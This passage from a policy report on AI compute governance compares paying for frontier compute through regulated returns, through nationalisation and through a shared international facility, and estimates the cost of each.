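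Customers would also pay for each replacement, so this is one of the few proposals that include a way to fund the next generation of hardware. The usual objection is that a company that earns a return on everything it builds has a reason to build too much. Compute is also less of a natural monopoly than a power line, since customers can choose between several cloud providers.

### Nationalisation and a shared international facility

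Nationalisation would give a government full control of the machines and make it pay all their costs. The American constitution would require the US government to compensate the owners. At September 2026 prices for new H100 servers, the 3.5 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were using at the end of 2025 would cost about $142 billion. Used chips would be cheaper, but the three companies have added much more compute since then. Excluding electricity and staff, replacing 3.5 million H100-equivalents every five years would cost about $28 billion a year, more than three times the National Science Foundation's latest budget.

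The three main bills would all leave the machines in private hands. A government could direct the most dangerous work through evaluators and shutdown orders for much less money than by buying the machines, and investors would bear the loss if the chips became worthless. The case for public ownership is stronger when the government wants to decide who gets computing time, as with Isambard-AI.

Several governments could instead build one large facility together. Sastry and colleagues list a joint AI megaproject among their options, along with rules that would require several parties to approve a risky training run. Members could see what ran on the machine, so no single country could use it in secret. The EU's supercomputers are already jointly funded, but they are far smaller and give their funders no power over private training.

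A shared facility would need members willing to pay for it indefinitely. Chips like those at Abilene cost about $40 billion, so replacing them every five years would cost $8 billion a year, and running the site would cost nearly $1 billion a year more. If twenty countries split that equally, each would pay about $450 million a year, several times the €100 million that France has pledged for the first phase of the EU's gigafactories. The members would also have to agree on a host country, which would control the facility's electricity supply and physical access to it. Unless they also restricted large private clusters, developers could keep training frontier models on those.
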